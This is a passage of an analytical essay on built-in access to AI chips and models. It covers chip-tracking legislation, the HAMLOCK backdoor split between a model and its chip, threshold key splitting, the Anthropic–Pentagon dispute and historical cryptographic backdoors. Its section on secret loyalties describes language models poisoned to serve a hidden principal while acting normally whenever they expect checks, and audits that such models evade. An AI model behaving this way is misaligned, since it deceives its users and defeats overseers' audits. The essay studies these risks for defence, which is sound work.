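The industry continued to oppose the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae. That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version that gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirements, instead of the original 180 days. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill permits "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment ordering a study of further mechanisms and their costs.

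In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that having chips send a location signal was also the cheapest way to meet the requirement, according to an Infobae article citing MIT Technology Review. The magazine judged the signal the hardest option to evade. Foster told the magazine that Nvidia's representatives had assured him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this.

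Pressure on Nvidia increased in November because of reports about chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for alleged smuggling. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence tool and would inspect customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia announced no penalty for providers that fail to comply.

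Three days later Huang told a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips to China, and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). On the same day, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the Act is set to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. As of 5 December 2026 the Act was not yet law, because Congress still had to release the final text and pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

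The Act would let the government locate chips but not turn them off. Foster plans to propose that step in 2027, in a bill that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before it connects.

### Which functions the objections reach

Supporters of location checks argue that these add little to what is already in the chip. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is built into its processors. A landmark measures the chip's distance and confirms its identity, and doesn't need the data that the chip is processing. An attacker who took over every landmark could find data centres or issue false reports, but could not stop any chip. This is a good defence of location checks, but it doesn't support licences or remote shutdown.

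The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* exaggerates when it says that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring them. A manufacturer could still add one, and a later law could require it.

Nvidia's security argument is strongest against remote shutdown. Nvidia points out that its GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, and that a built-in kill switch would give attackers a single point from which to disable them. Licensing creates the same danger, because an attacker who disabled the issuer's servers for long enough could stop the same machines. The argument hardly applies to a location check that cannot affect the chip's operation.

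A location check can still help a spy, especially if it is part of a larger monitoring service. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on power, utilisation and errors, from which a competitor might learn how busy a data centre is. Customers can read the source code of the program that collects these data, so the program is not a backdoor. But the new requirement weakens Nvidia's earlier distinction between hardware controls and software that the user chooses, because a cloud provider that must install the program has given only limited consent.

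The commercial objection applies to all three functions, because buyers may suspect that a chip with a location check also has a shutdown function. China's regulator mentioned both in one sentence. Even if a chip has no shutdown function today, whoever signs its firmware might add a licence check in a later update. Transformer described the fear that mandatory tracking could drive foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, though it judged those suppliers far behind in quality and scale. Export bans have already cut Nvidia's sales in China, so those sales can't show how large this effect would be.

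Nvidia now requires some customers to use tracking, which makes the industry's claim that it is unworkable less credible. But those customers have strong reasons to cooperate, so their use of the tool does not show how well it would work against a smuggler.

### HAMLOCK

A buyer checking a manufacturer's assurances has a harder task than someone inspecting a model, as an experiment called HAMLOCK shows. Researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida split a backdoor between a model that classifies images and the chip that runs it. They altered at most three of the model's neurons to produce unusually high values when an image contained the trigger. Extra circuits in the chip detected these values and changed the answer.

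Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that the simplest version of the backdoor misclassified every triggered image in all four test datasets when the model ran on the altered chip. Without the altered chip, the model misclassified less than 1% of them. Two programs that check models for tampering found nothing, and tools that examine individual inputs did little better than chance. The same tools detected the same trigger almost every time when the researchers planted it entirely in the model, as is usual.

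Cleaning the model with fine-tuning and pruning also left the backdoor fully effective. In one run the defender had real triggered images, but the model was already classifying these correctly, so retraining on them strengthened its response to the trigger. The extra circuits took up at most about 0.1% of the chip's area. Their power use was small enough to pass for ordinary variation between chips, although it reached a few percent in one design.

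The attack requires access to the chip's design or manufacture, as well as knowledge of the model's weights and layout. These conditions can be met when a company sends its model to a contractor to be built into a custom chip. They are harder to meet with Nvidia's general-purpose GPUs, whose designers don't know which models customers will run. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, expects the method to extend to language models on custom chips, and the team is working on this.

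Bhunia recommends inspecting the finished silicon and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs. Attestation would not be enough, because it checks the firmware against the manufacturer's reference values and does not examine the circuits. If the buyer suspects the manufacturer, passing this check is weak evidence that even the firmware is safe, because the manufacturer supplied the signing key and the reference values.

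## Who holds the key

A signature check stops people without the private key from forging a command, but it accepts any command signed with that key. The signer might be a thief, someone who bought the key, an employee obeying a court order, or an authorised key holder acting for their own purposes. Protection therefore has to come from how an organisation divides the key, stores it and records its use.

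### Twenty copies or five shares

Suppose a developer gives twenty people a copy of the same key, and each has a 1% chance a year of leaking it. The key stays secret for five years only if none of the twenty leaks it in any of those years, so the chance of a leak is

$$
1-(1-0.01)^{20\times 5}=1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%
$$

More careful people would help less than one might hope. At 0.2% a year each, the chance of a leak is still 18%.

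Now suppose the developer splits the key into five shares, any three of which are enough to sign. At the same 1% a year, each holder has a chance p = 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9% of leaking a share within five years. An attacker needs at least three shares, and the chance that so many leak is

$$
\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{5-k}\approx 0.1\%
$$

Part of this improvement comes from trusting fewer people. If each of the five holders had a full copy of the key, the chance of a leak would be 22%. Splitting the key further reduces it to 0.1%.

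The second calculation assumes that leaks are independent, which they often aren't. The five holders may use the same brand of phone, work in the same building or answer to the same manager. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a single event, such as a flaw in the storage software, exposes all five shares. Over five years that adds a risk of about 4.9%, about 45 times the risk from separate leaks. Storing the shares on different equipment in different organisations would help against such an event, but adding more shares wouldn't.

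Someone who wants to buy the key can choose which holder to approach. If twenty people each hold a full copy, he can look for the one with gambling debts. If the key is split so that three shares are needed, he has to recruit three people, any of whom may report him. If each would independently report him with a probability of 50%, his chance of not being reported is 50% with one person and 12.5% with three.

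### Threshold signing

The usual way to split a key comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir, who published it in 1979. The key s is the value at zero of a curve whose other coefficients are random, and each holder gets one point on the curve. Take s = 7 and the curve f(x) = 7 + 2x + x². The first three holders get f(1) = 10, f(2) = 15 and f(3) = 22. Any three points determine a curve of this kind, and these three give back the key:

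$$
s = 3f(1)-3f(2)+f(3)=30-45+22=7
$$

Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a very large prime number, and then two points reveal nothing at all about s.

If the holders had to rebuild the key every time they signed something, the computer that rebuilt it would briefly contain the whole key, and a thief could wait there. Threshold signing avoids this. In a scheme called BLS, the signature on a message m is s·H(m), where H(m) is a point on an elliptic curve computed from the message. Each holder multiplies H(m) by his own share and sends only the result. The same recipe then combines the three results:

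$$
s\,H(m)=3\,[f(1)H(m)]-3\,[f(2)H(m)]+[f(3)H(m)]
$$

The holders can also create their shares jointly, so that no machine ever contains the full secret key. The result is an ordinary signature, so the model or chip that checks it needs no changes. Signing is harder to split this way under the post-quantum signature standard, because the procedure discards some attempts based on values that involve the secret key.

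Splitting the key makes it less available. When signing requires three of five shares, the other holders can still sign if two are ill or lose their shares, but if three lose theirs, nobody can sign again. An emergency shutdown also has to wait until three people have read the request and agreed to it, and the developer may not have that long.

### Storage and public logs

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that creates a private key internally and signs messages on request, but is built never to release the key. Neither the key's holder nor malware on the holder's computer can copy it. Malware that controls the holder's account can still use the device to sign messages, but only until the organisation closes the account. If the key were instead stored in a file, an attacker who copied it could use it until every system stopped accepting it.

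A public log can expose secret use of the key. The developer can design the check to accept a command only if it comes with a receipt from a log that anyone can read. Web browsers already require something similar for the certificates that identify websites. The log's operator arranges the entries in a tree of hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, and outsiders keep copies of the top hash. The operator can't remove or alter an entry without changing that hash. In a log with a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that an entry is present. Requests about dangerous chemistry shouldn't be public, so the log would hold only a hash of each request, and an auditor would see the text.

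| Threat | Threshold signing | Tamper-resistant storage | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief breaks into one holder's computer | He gets one share, which is too little | He can request signatures but not copy the key | Reveals any command he signs |
| A holder sells access | The buyer needs three sellers | The holder can sell signatures but not the key | Reveals each new signature |
| A court orders the holders to sign | Helps only if enough holders are beyond its reach | No help | Reveals that they signed |
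| Three holders agree to misuse the key | No help | No help | Reveals the misuse afterwards |

A log helps only if somebody reads it and can act on it. It also records only the signing of commands, so someone with a downloaded model can replay an old command and its receipt without creating a new entry.

### Compelled use

If all five holders work for one company, a single court order can cover all of them. Holders in several countries would be harder to compel, but each of those countries could obstruct a legitimate command.

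A government may also leave the key with the company and order the company to use it. The US government threatened something close to this in February 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply its Claude models without restrictions on their use. The Act lets the government direct private production for national defence.

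Hegseth didn't carry out that threat, but it illustrates a drawback of building an unlocking mechanism. If a model's limits come from its training, a company that receives such an order has to train a different model, which takes time and gives its lawyers grounds to contest the order. A company with an unlocking key can comply almost immediately, so it will struggle to argue that the order is too burdensome.

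### Secret loyalties

An insider who can influence training may not need the official key, because he can try to make the model work for him. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a secretly loyal AI as one that covertly pursues the goals of a particular actor, called its principal, while appearing to operate normally.

An employee who prepares training data could try to build a hidden loyalty into a model, and so could an executive who can order changes without explaining them. A foreign intelligence service might recruit such an employee or break into the company's systems. An outsider could plant text on websites that the developer later collects, but couldn't see whether the training worked. The most worrying case is a loyal model that helps train its successor and passes the loyalty on.

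An attacker who installs an ordinary backdoor decides in advance what the model will do and when, while one who installs a secret loyalty supplies only a goal and leaves the model to choose when and how to act on it. A model loyal to one bank might give a rival's customers slightly worse advice in one conversation, then behave normally in the next because it predicts that someone will check the answer. A scanner that looks for a recurring trigger string would find none. Some loyalties could also have a password, but the model would still choose its own actions after receiving it.

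Defenders have some advantages, according to the essay. Only a limited number of governments, companies and powerful people are plausible principals, so testers can check for loyalty to each one, although each check takes far more work than trying a trigger. A loyal model has to evaluate whether to act even when it decides not to, and traces of this might show up in its written reasoning or in the probabilities it gives to actions it doesn't take. To last, a loyalty also has to reach the next model through its training data, its weights or the instructions that shape it, so a company can concentrate its safeguards on those routes.

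Filtering the training data is a less certain defence. The essay cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. A general loyalty would probably need many more, according to the essay, which would give filters more chances to catch them. But the essay also describes Phantom Transfer, an attack that made models favour the United Kingdom by training them on examples from which researchers had removed every explicit reference to the country. Filtering failed even when the AI judge doing it had exact details of how the attack worked. Naming the UK as a favourite country is far from scheming on its behalf, and it is not known whether the method could produce such scheming.

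*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that testing the finished model is difficult too. The models it studied were trained to be loyal under conditions that were kept private. The auditing methods included asking a model whom it served, when and how, and starting its answer for it with an admission of loyalty. The researchers checked 20 cases by hand for each trained model and confirmed the loyal behaviour in 40% to 70% of them. But the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts 70% of the time before it was trained to be loyal. An auditor who saw one of these answers could easily accuse a clean model, or get used to such answers and dismiss a real warning.

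Because tests of the finished model are weak, security depends heavily on controlling who can change it. A company can require people from separate teams to approve each change to the training data and the weights, and keep records that none of them can edit. It can also compare the weights in use with the approved file to detect a later substitution.

### Cover for an insider

An official access mechanism could hide a backdoor planted by an insider, especially if the company keeps the mechanism secret. Suppose only a few people know that the chemistry model has an unlocking phrase. An engineer finds strange training examples, or a scanner result that suggests a trigger, asks about it, and hears that the matter is known and confidential. The engineer couldn't tell from that answer whether the evidence came from the official phrase or from another backdoor.

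The insider could also make the model's loyalty to him appear only in sessions opened by the official trigger. Outside auditors without a key would never see those sessions. If the mechanism uses signatures, he could take it over by replacing the developer's public key with his own.

Someone who holds the key may not need to add anything, because a key that unlocks dangerous abilities is already useful to him. Officials have been able to abuse wiretap systems built for lawful use in the same way. Even if the key only restores strict refusals, he could use it to stop a model that the company relies on to monitor other models.

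Openness makes it much harder to pass off an unauthorised backdoor as the official mechanism. If the company announces that the mechanism exists, states what it does, publishes the public key and gives auditors a working test key, then any other triggered behaviour is unauthorised by definition. But openness doesn't make an unlocking key any less useful to a dishonest holder. The worst choice is therefore a secret mechanism that unlocks abilities, because it can disguise other backdoors and its key is worth misusing. A published mechanism that can only restrict the model adds little to what an insider could do anyway.

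### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US government argued that Anthropic might have, or might create, hidden control over a model the military was using. The argument was part of a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

The California court's order sets out the background. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department later used Claude Gov, models for national-security customers. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, because it considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons and thought existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance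 AI makes possible. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

The government's argument was partly about Anthropic's access to Claude. In a March court filing reported by Dawn, it said Anthropic could try to disable Claude, or alter its behaviour before or during military operations, if the company felt someone was crossing its "red lines". In an internal memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned of a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

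The worry applies even if Anthropic meant no harm. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for operations that depend on that supplier. A commander has good reason to want to know before a battle whether a system will refuse an order.

Anthropic replied in April that it can't manipulate Claude once the model is running in the Pentagon's classified networks (Associated Press, 2026). Its brief said that it no longer has access at that point and that there is no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*).

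On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and cannot see the department's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot affect the model. Anthropic also cannot patch a deployed model like ordinary software. It has to supply a new model, which the department and outside cloud companies test before the department deploys it.

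Lin also traced how the government's position changed. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates, and the government eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". It now feared that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that many suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the law in question, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", did not cover a company that openly insisted on contract terms.

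On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. This designation rested on a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the majority took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

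The majority answered the point about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's description of the company as "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". This is compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, because Anthropic can't enforce the policy on a copy that the department already runs but could train a restriction into the next version.

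Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had aimed the law at subversion and deception, and that under the majority's reading a contractor must accept the government's terms or risk being labeled a national-security threat. National Law Review points out that this broad reading could cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, or any developer who can send out updates.

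Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had extended a law about hostile foreign actors to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November because, in its view, the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in effect unless a court decides otherwise.

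### Why absence is hard to prove

The department can independently check Anthropic's claim that it cannot reach a deployed model. The model runs on networks the department controls, so its engineers can look for a connection to the company and cut any they find. The government stopped disputing the claim within weeks.

A claim that the weights contain no hidden behaviour is different because it covers every possible input. If the department tries 10,000 realistic prompts and Claude handles all of them properly, a standard statistical rule lets the department be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of the same kind. But this doesn't rule out a trigger that the testers would never think to include. Trigger scanners miss some backdoors, and cryptographers have shown that certain backdoors would escape every practical test. Even if Anthropic handed over the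 weights, the training data and all its records, a determined sceptic could still say that there was a trigger he hadn't found. Nvidia has the same problem when it assures China's regulator that its chips have no remote shutdown.

Neither side could settle the matter by examining the model, so much depended on what each court asked the government to show. Lin looked for an articulable reason to believe Anthropic would sabotage its product and found none. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the department's fear was reasonable under a law under which motive is irrelevant, and found that it was. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

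A customer in the department's position can still limit what it has to take on trust. It can keep its own copy of the model, decide when to replace it, and use the old version while testing the new one. But each replacement may contain something the tests miss, and a customer that refuses replacements falls further behind every few months.

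## What happened to earlier built-in access

Governments and companies built access mechanisms into telephones, firewalls and disc players long before anyone trained a trigger into a language model. Some failed within a year and others lasted for decades. Researchers have worked out exactly what went wrong in several cases.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls between ordinary telephones. US officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly designed an alternative. Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the company withdrew the original device and put the NSA's design into its replacement. In return, the government agreed to buy a large number of the new devices.

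The government announced this design, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. It combined a strong cipher with key escrow, an arrangement in which a third party keeps a copy of the key. Each chip had its own secret unit key, and two federal agencies were to hold half of it each. When two chips began a conversation, they agreed on a temporary session key. The sending chip then transmitted a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF:

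$$
\text{LEAF}=E_{\text{family}}\big(\,\underbrace{\text{serial number}}_{32\text{ bits}}\;\|\;\underbrace{E_{\text{unit}}(\text{session key})}_{80\text{ bits}}\;\|\;\underbrace{\text{checksum}}_{16\text{ bits}}\,\big)
$$

E stands for encryption with the named key. All Clipper chips shared the family key. To read a recorded conversation, the police would use the family key to remove the outer layer of encryption and find the chip's serial number. With legal authorisation, they would then get both halves of that chip's unit key from the agencies and use the unit key to recover the session key.

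The receiving chip refused to decrypt anything until it had a LEAF that looked valid. But it didn't know the sender's unit key, so it couldn't tell whether the encrypted session key inside was genuine. It could check only the checksum, as Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, pointed out. A checksum of 16 bits has 65,536 possible values, so about one random string in 65,536 will pass. Blaze had a card from the NSA that contained a version of the chip, and it took 38 milliseconds to test each string:

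$$
65{,}536\times 38\ \text{ms}\approx 42\ \text{minutes}
$$

The search took an average of 42 minutes to produce a false LEAF that any unmodified Clipper device would accept, or less than 45 seconds with 60 cards. The police would find only random numbers in that LEAF. The delay was too long for telephone calls but tolerable for email and stored files, and users needed only software that someone else could write and post online. Two people who both wanted to avoid the police could do so even more easily, because the recipient's chip would accept a LEAF it had generated itself and the sender didn't have to transmit one.

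NIST (1994) replied that the design had met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications while preserving lawful wiretaps. This defence was fair for telephone calls but not for email. With a 64-bit checksum, the random search would have taken one card about 22 billion years, but Blaze expected that adding it would require re-engineering many of the chips and protocols. He also considered a chip that locked itself after too many false LEAFs, but objected that an enemy could disable it by adding noise to the line. In *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* (1995), Frankel and Yung reported further attacks on Clipper and other escrow designs.

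By 1996 Clipper had failed commercially. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with it. Blaze thinks it would have failed even without his paper, because it required special hardware at a time when encryption was becoming free software, and because the store of unit keys would have been a very attractive target. But users could get around the government's access a year after it was announced without anyone attacking that store, while the authorized holders still had both halves of every key.

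### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys. It usually computes them from a secret number called the state, and anyone who learns the state can predict all the numbers that follow. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a random number generator of this kind, Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had designed.

The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working out the multiplier from the result is infeasible. If s is the state and x(·) takes the first coordinate of a point, each step computes

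$$
\text{output}=x(sQ)\qquad\qquad \text{next state}=x(sP)
$$

Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. He can multiply the point behind the output by d:

$$
d\,(sQ)=s\,(dQ)=sP
$$

This gives him the next state. The same thing happens with ordinary numbers. If Q is 5, P is 15 and s is 7, the output is 7 × 5 = 35. Multiplying it by d = 3 gives 105, which is also 7 × 15. With ordinary numbers anyone could find d by dividing 15 by 5, but for points on the curve there is no known practical way to do it. However, the person who chose the points could easily know d by picking it first, along with either P or Q, and computing the other point from them.

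The generator omits two of the 32 bytes of x(sQ) from its output, so the holder of d has to try 65,536 possibilities, which is quick. In effect, Q is a public key and d is the private key. The design follows Kerckhoffs's rule, because knowing how it works doesn't help anyone who lacks d.

In August 2007, Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson publicly demonstrated the problem with points of their own, but they couldn't prove that the NSA knew d for the standard's points. NIST kept the generator in its standard for another six years, until documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strongly implied that the NSA had made it breakable on purpose. NIST then advised against using it. The Reuters story *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (Claims Journal, 2020) reports that the security company RSA had accepted a $10 million contract to include the generator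 in a widely used product. RSA said it would never knowingly have installed a backdoor.

### Juniper's firewalls

The events at Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, were worse than a disputed standard. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed them from dozens of versions of the software in Juniper's NetScreen firewalls, which companies used to encrypt traffic between offices.

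Juniper added Dual_EC_DRBG in October 2008. As precautions, it used its own Q instead of the standard one and passed the output through a second generator, which should have hidden the numbers an attacker needs. But the second generator never ran, because it shared a counter with another part of the program that always set the counter to its final value first. The same release lengthened a random number that the firewall sends unencrypted at the start of each connection, from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes to recover the state, so the old length would have been safe.

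Juniper has never explained how it generated its Q, so nobody outside the company knows whether anyone had the matching d. In 2016 Juniper told a researcher that it had installed the generator as a "customer requirement", according to Claims Journal. The researcher believes the customer was a US government agency.

In 2012 an intruder with access to Juniper's source code replaced Q with another point and changed nothing else except the expected answer in a self-test. The intruder presumably knew the d for the new point, which would have made it possible to decrypt recorded traffic. Juniper distributed the altered software to customers as an official release for more than three years. To confirm that the attack works, the researchers bought a firewall, installed their own Q and decrypted three kinds of connection from the recorded traffic alone.

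The intruder didn't need the original d and had very little to build, because Juniper had already put in everything except a key that he controlled. Checkoway and colleagues note that adding such access from scratch would normally take extensive changes, which a reviewer is more likely to notice. Testing the output would not have exposed the change either, because the numbers look equally random with any Q. An accredited laboratory had certified the software without noticing that the second generator was idle.

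Juniper found the change in a code review and announced it in December 2015. Its first fix restored the old Q. Juniper removed the generator in 2016, according to CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*. In 2020 Juniper told members of Congress that an unnamed national government had converted the NSA's mechanism. Two people familiar with the case told Reuters that investigators blamed China. China's foreign ministry called accusations without conclusive evidence irresponsible and pointed out that the NSA had created the backdoor.

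Former intelligence officials told Reuters that the NSA now must weigh the possible damage before it seeks a backdoor, and must arrange for a warning if an adversary takes it over. The agency told a senator's staff that it had written a "lessons learned" report on Juniper and similar incidents, but later said it couldn't find the document.

### Wiretap systems

Telephone companies in most countries can send the police a copy of a customer's calls when a court orders it. No secret key protects this function, so whoever controls the telephone exchange can use it.

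The Greek branch of Vodafone acquired the wiretapping function in 2003 as part of a software upgrade from Ericsson, which made its exchanges. Prevelakis and Spinellis explain in *The Athens Affair* (2007) that the complete product had one part that copied calls and another that let operators enter each court order and kept a list of them. Vodafone hadn't bought the second part, so its exchanges could tap telephones but had no list of authorised taps to compare with the active ones.

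In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed hidden software on three of the exchanges, and they later added a fourth. The software used the copying function to tap about 100 mobile phones, including those of the prime minister, his wife and several ministers, and sent the calls to other mobile phones. It was about 6,500 lines long and removed itself from the lists that technicians would check. It also let the intruders switch off the exchange's log and reach the wiretap controls by typing six spaces after an ordinary command.

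The taps ran for about seven months. In January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson looked into the fault, found the software and told Vodafone on 4 March. Vodafone removed it within days, which warned the intruders before the police could trace the phones that received the calls. Vodafone also wiped some access logs in an upgrade and destroyed the visitors' books for the relevant period. The regulator fined Vodafone €76 million, but the intruders were still unidentified when Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote about the case.

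Spinellis relates on his blog that Blaze took the case as evidence that built-in wiretap functions attract abuse, and that the cryptographer Steven Bellovin agreed but put more weight on logging and procedures. The details support Bellovin's emphasis, but intruders who control an exchange can falsify a list stored on it, so the comparison has to run on a separate computer, as Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend.

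A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese government hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several of these companies and might have had access to their wiretap systems for months. The following month, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed that hackers linked to China had copied some information about court-ordered requests. The hackers had also taken call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

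The public statements do not establish that the intruders got in through the wiretap systems, so the intrusion is weaker evidence than the Greek case that built-in access makes a network easier to attack. But the systems did make the break-in more valuable, because a foreign intelligence service can use a list of wiretap targets to learn which of its agents the police have noticed. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) reports that Chinese agents had already broken into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably for the same reason.

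### DVD encryption

The film industry faced a different problem, because it had to ship its keys to the people it was guarding against. From 1996, film studios encrypted their DVDs so that only licensed players could read them. Each disc had its own key and carried around 400 encrypted copies of it, one for each key the industry could give to manufacturers. A player used its manufacturer's key to decrypt one of the copies.

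Every player therefore contained a secret that its owner was not supposed to find. In 1999 programmers extracted a key from a software player that protected it badly. That October a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, published DeCSS, a program that decrypted the discs. The keys were also only 40 bits long, and the cipher was weak. Within weeks of DeCSS's release, Frank Stevenson published a way to compute a disc's key in under a minute without knowing any player's key.

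The designers had planned for leaks. If a manufacturer's key got out, the industry could leave the matching copy off future discs so the leaked key would not open them. But the industry couldn't change discs already sold, and after Stevenson's attack the player keys no longer mattered. The protection had lasted about three years. Licensed players kept using the protection because it still stopped casual copying and companies that broke the licence could be sued.

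### The elliptic-curve seeds

Suspicion of built-in access can also last for decades without good evidence. In 2000 NIST published five elliptic curves for digital signatures, and these curves now protect much of the web. A program had computed each curve partly by running a starting number, called a seed, through a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. The NSA had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from.

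The hash function stopped the NSA from choosing a curve directly. But if the agency knew of a secret weakness that affects one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds until one produced a weak curve. The NSA could have ended this suspicion by explaining how it generated the seeds. According to *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023), Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who reportedly generated them in 1997, tried to reconstruct them but had forgotten the phrase he used. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a reward for finding the phrase.

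In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its models had traced the seeds of the NIST elliptic curves to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Valsorda reproduced the result and reported it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. Solinas's memory that the seeds came from a phrase was apparently mistaken, and a backdoor in the curves is now much less plausible.

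Dual_EC_DRBG and the elliptic-curve seeds both involved unexplained numbers from the NSA. Anyone could see from Dual_EC_DRBG's equations that the person who chose P and Q might hold a private key, d, whereas the theory about the seeds also required a weakness in elliptic curves that no outsider had found. A developer can avoid both problems by publishing the origin of every constant at the start. If the NSA had computed Q by hashing a published phrase, nobody could have known d.

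### "Keys Under Doormats" and the replies

From 2014, American and British officials again asked for built-in access to encrypted messages and phones. Abelson and colleagues, a group of fifteen computer scientists and security experts that included Blaze and Bellovin, responded in 2015. Many of them had studied key escrow in 1997 and concluded that nobody knew how to build it on a large scale. They now thought built-in access would do even more damage than in 1997, because far more of daily life depended on encryption.

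They point out that good secure messaging systems delete each decryption key straight after use, so a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. Police access requires someone to keep the means of decrypting those messages. It also makes systems more complicated. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build the feature into their products, and its secret use would make it hard to test. Juniper's idle generator is an example of a mistake that went unnoticed in complicated code.

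The keys would also be an unusually valuable target. Security engineers normally split such a key among several people or keep it offline, but police want data quickly, which makes both precautions impractical. Finally, the group asked which governments would get access. If a British company's app has users in China, the Chinese police will want the same access as the British police.

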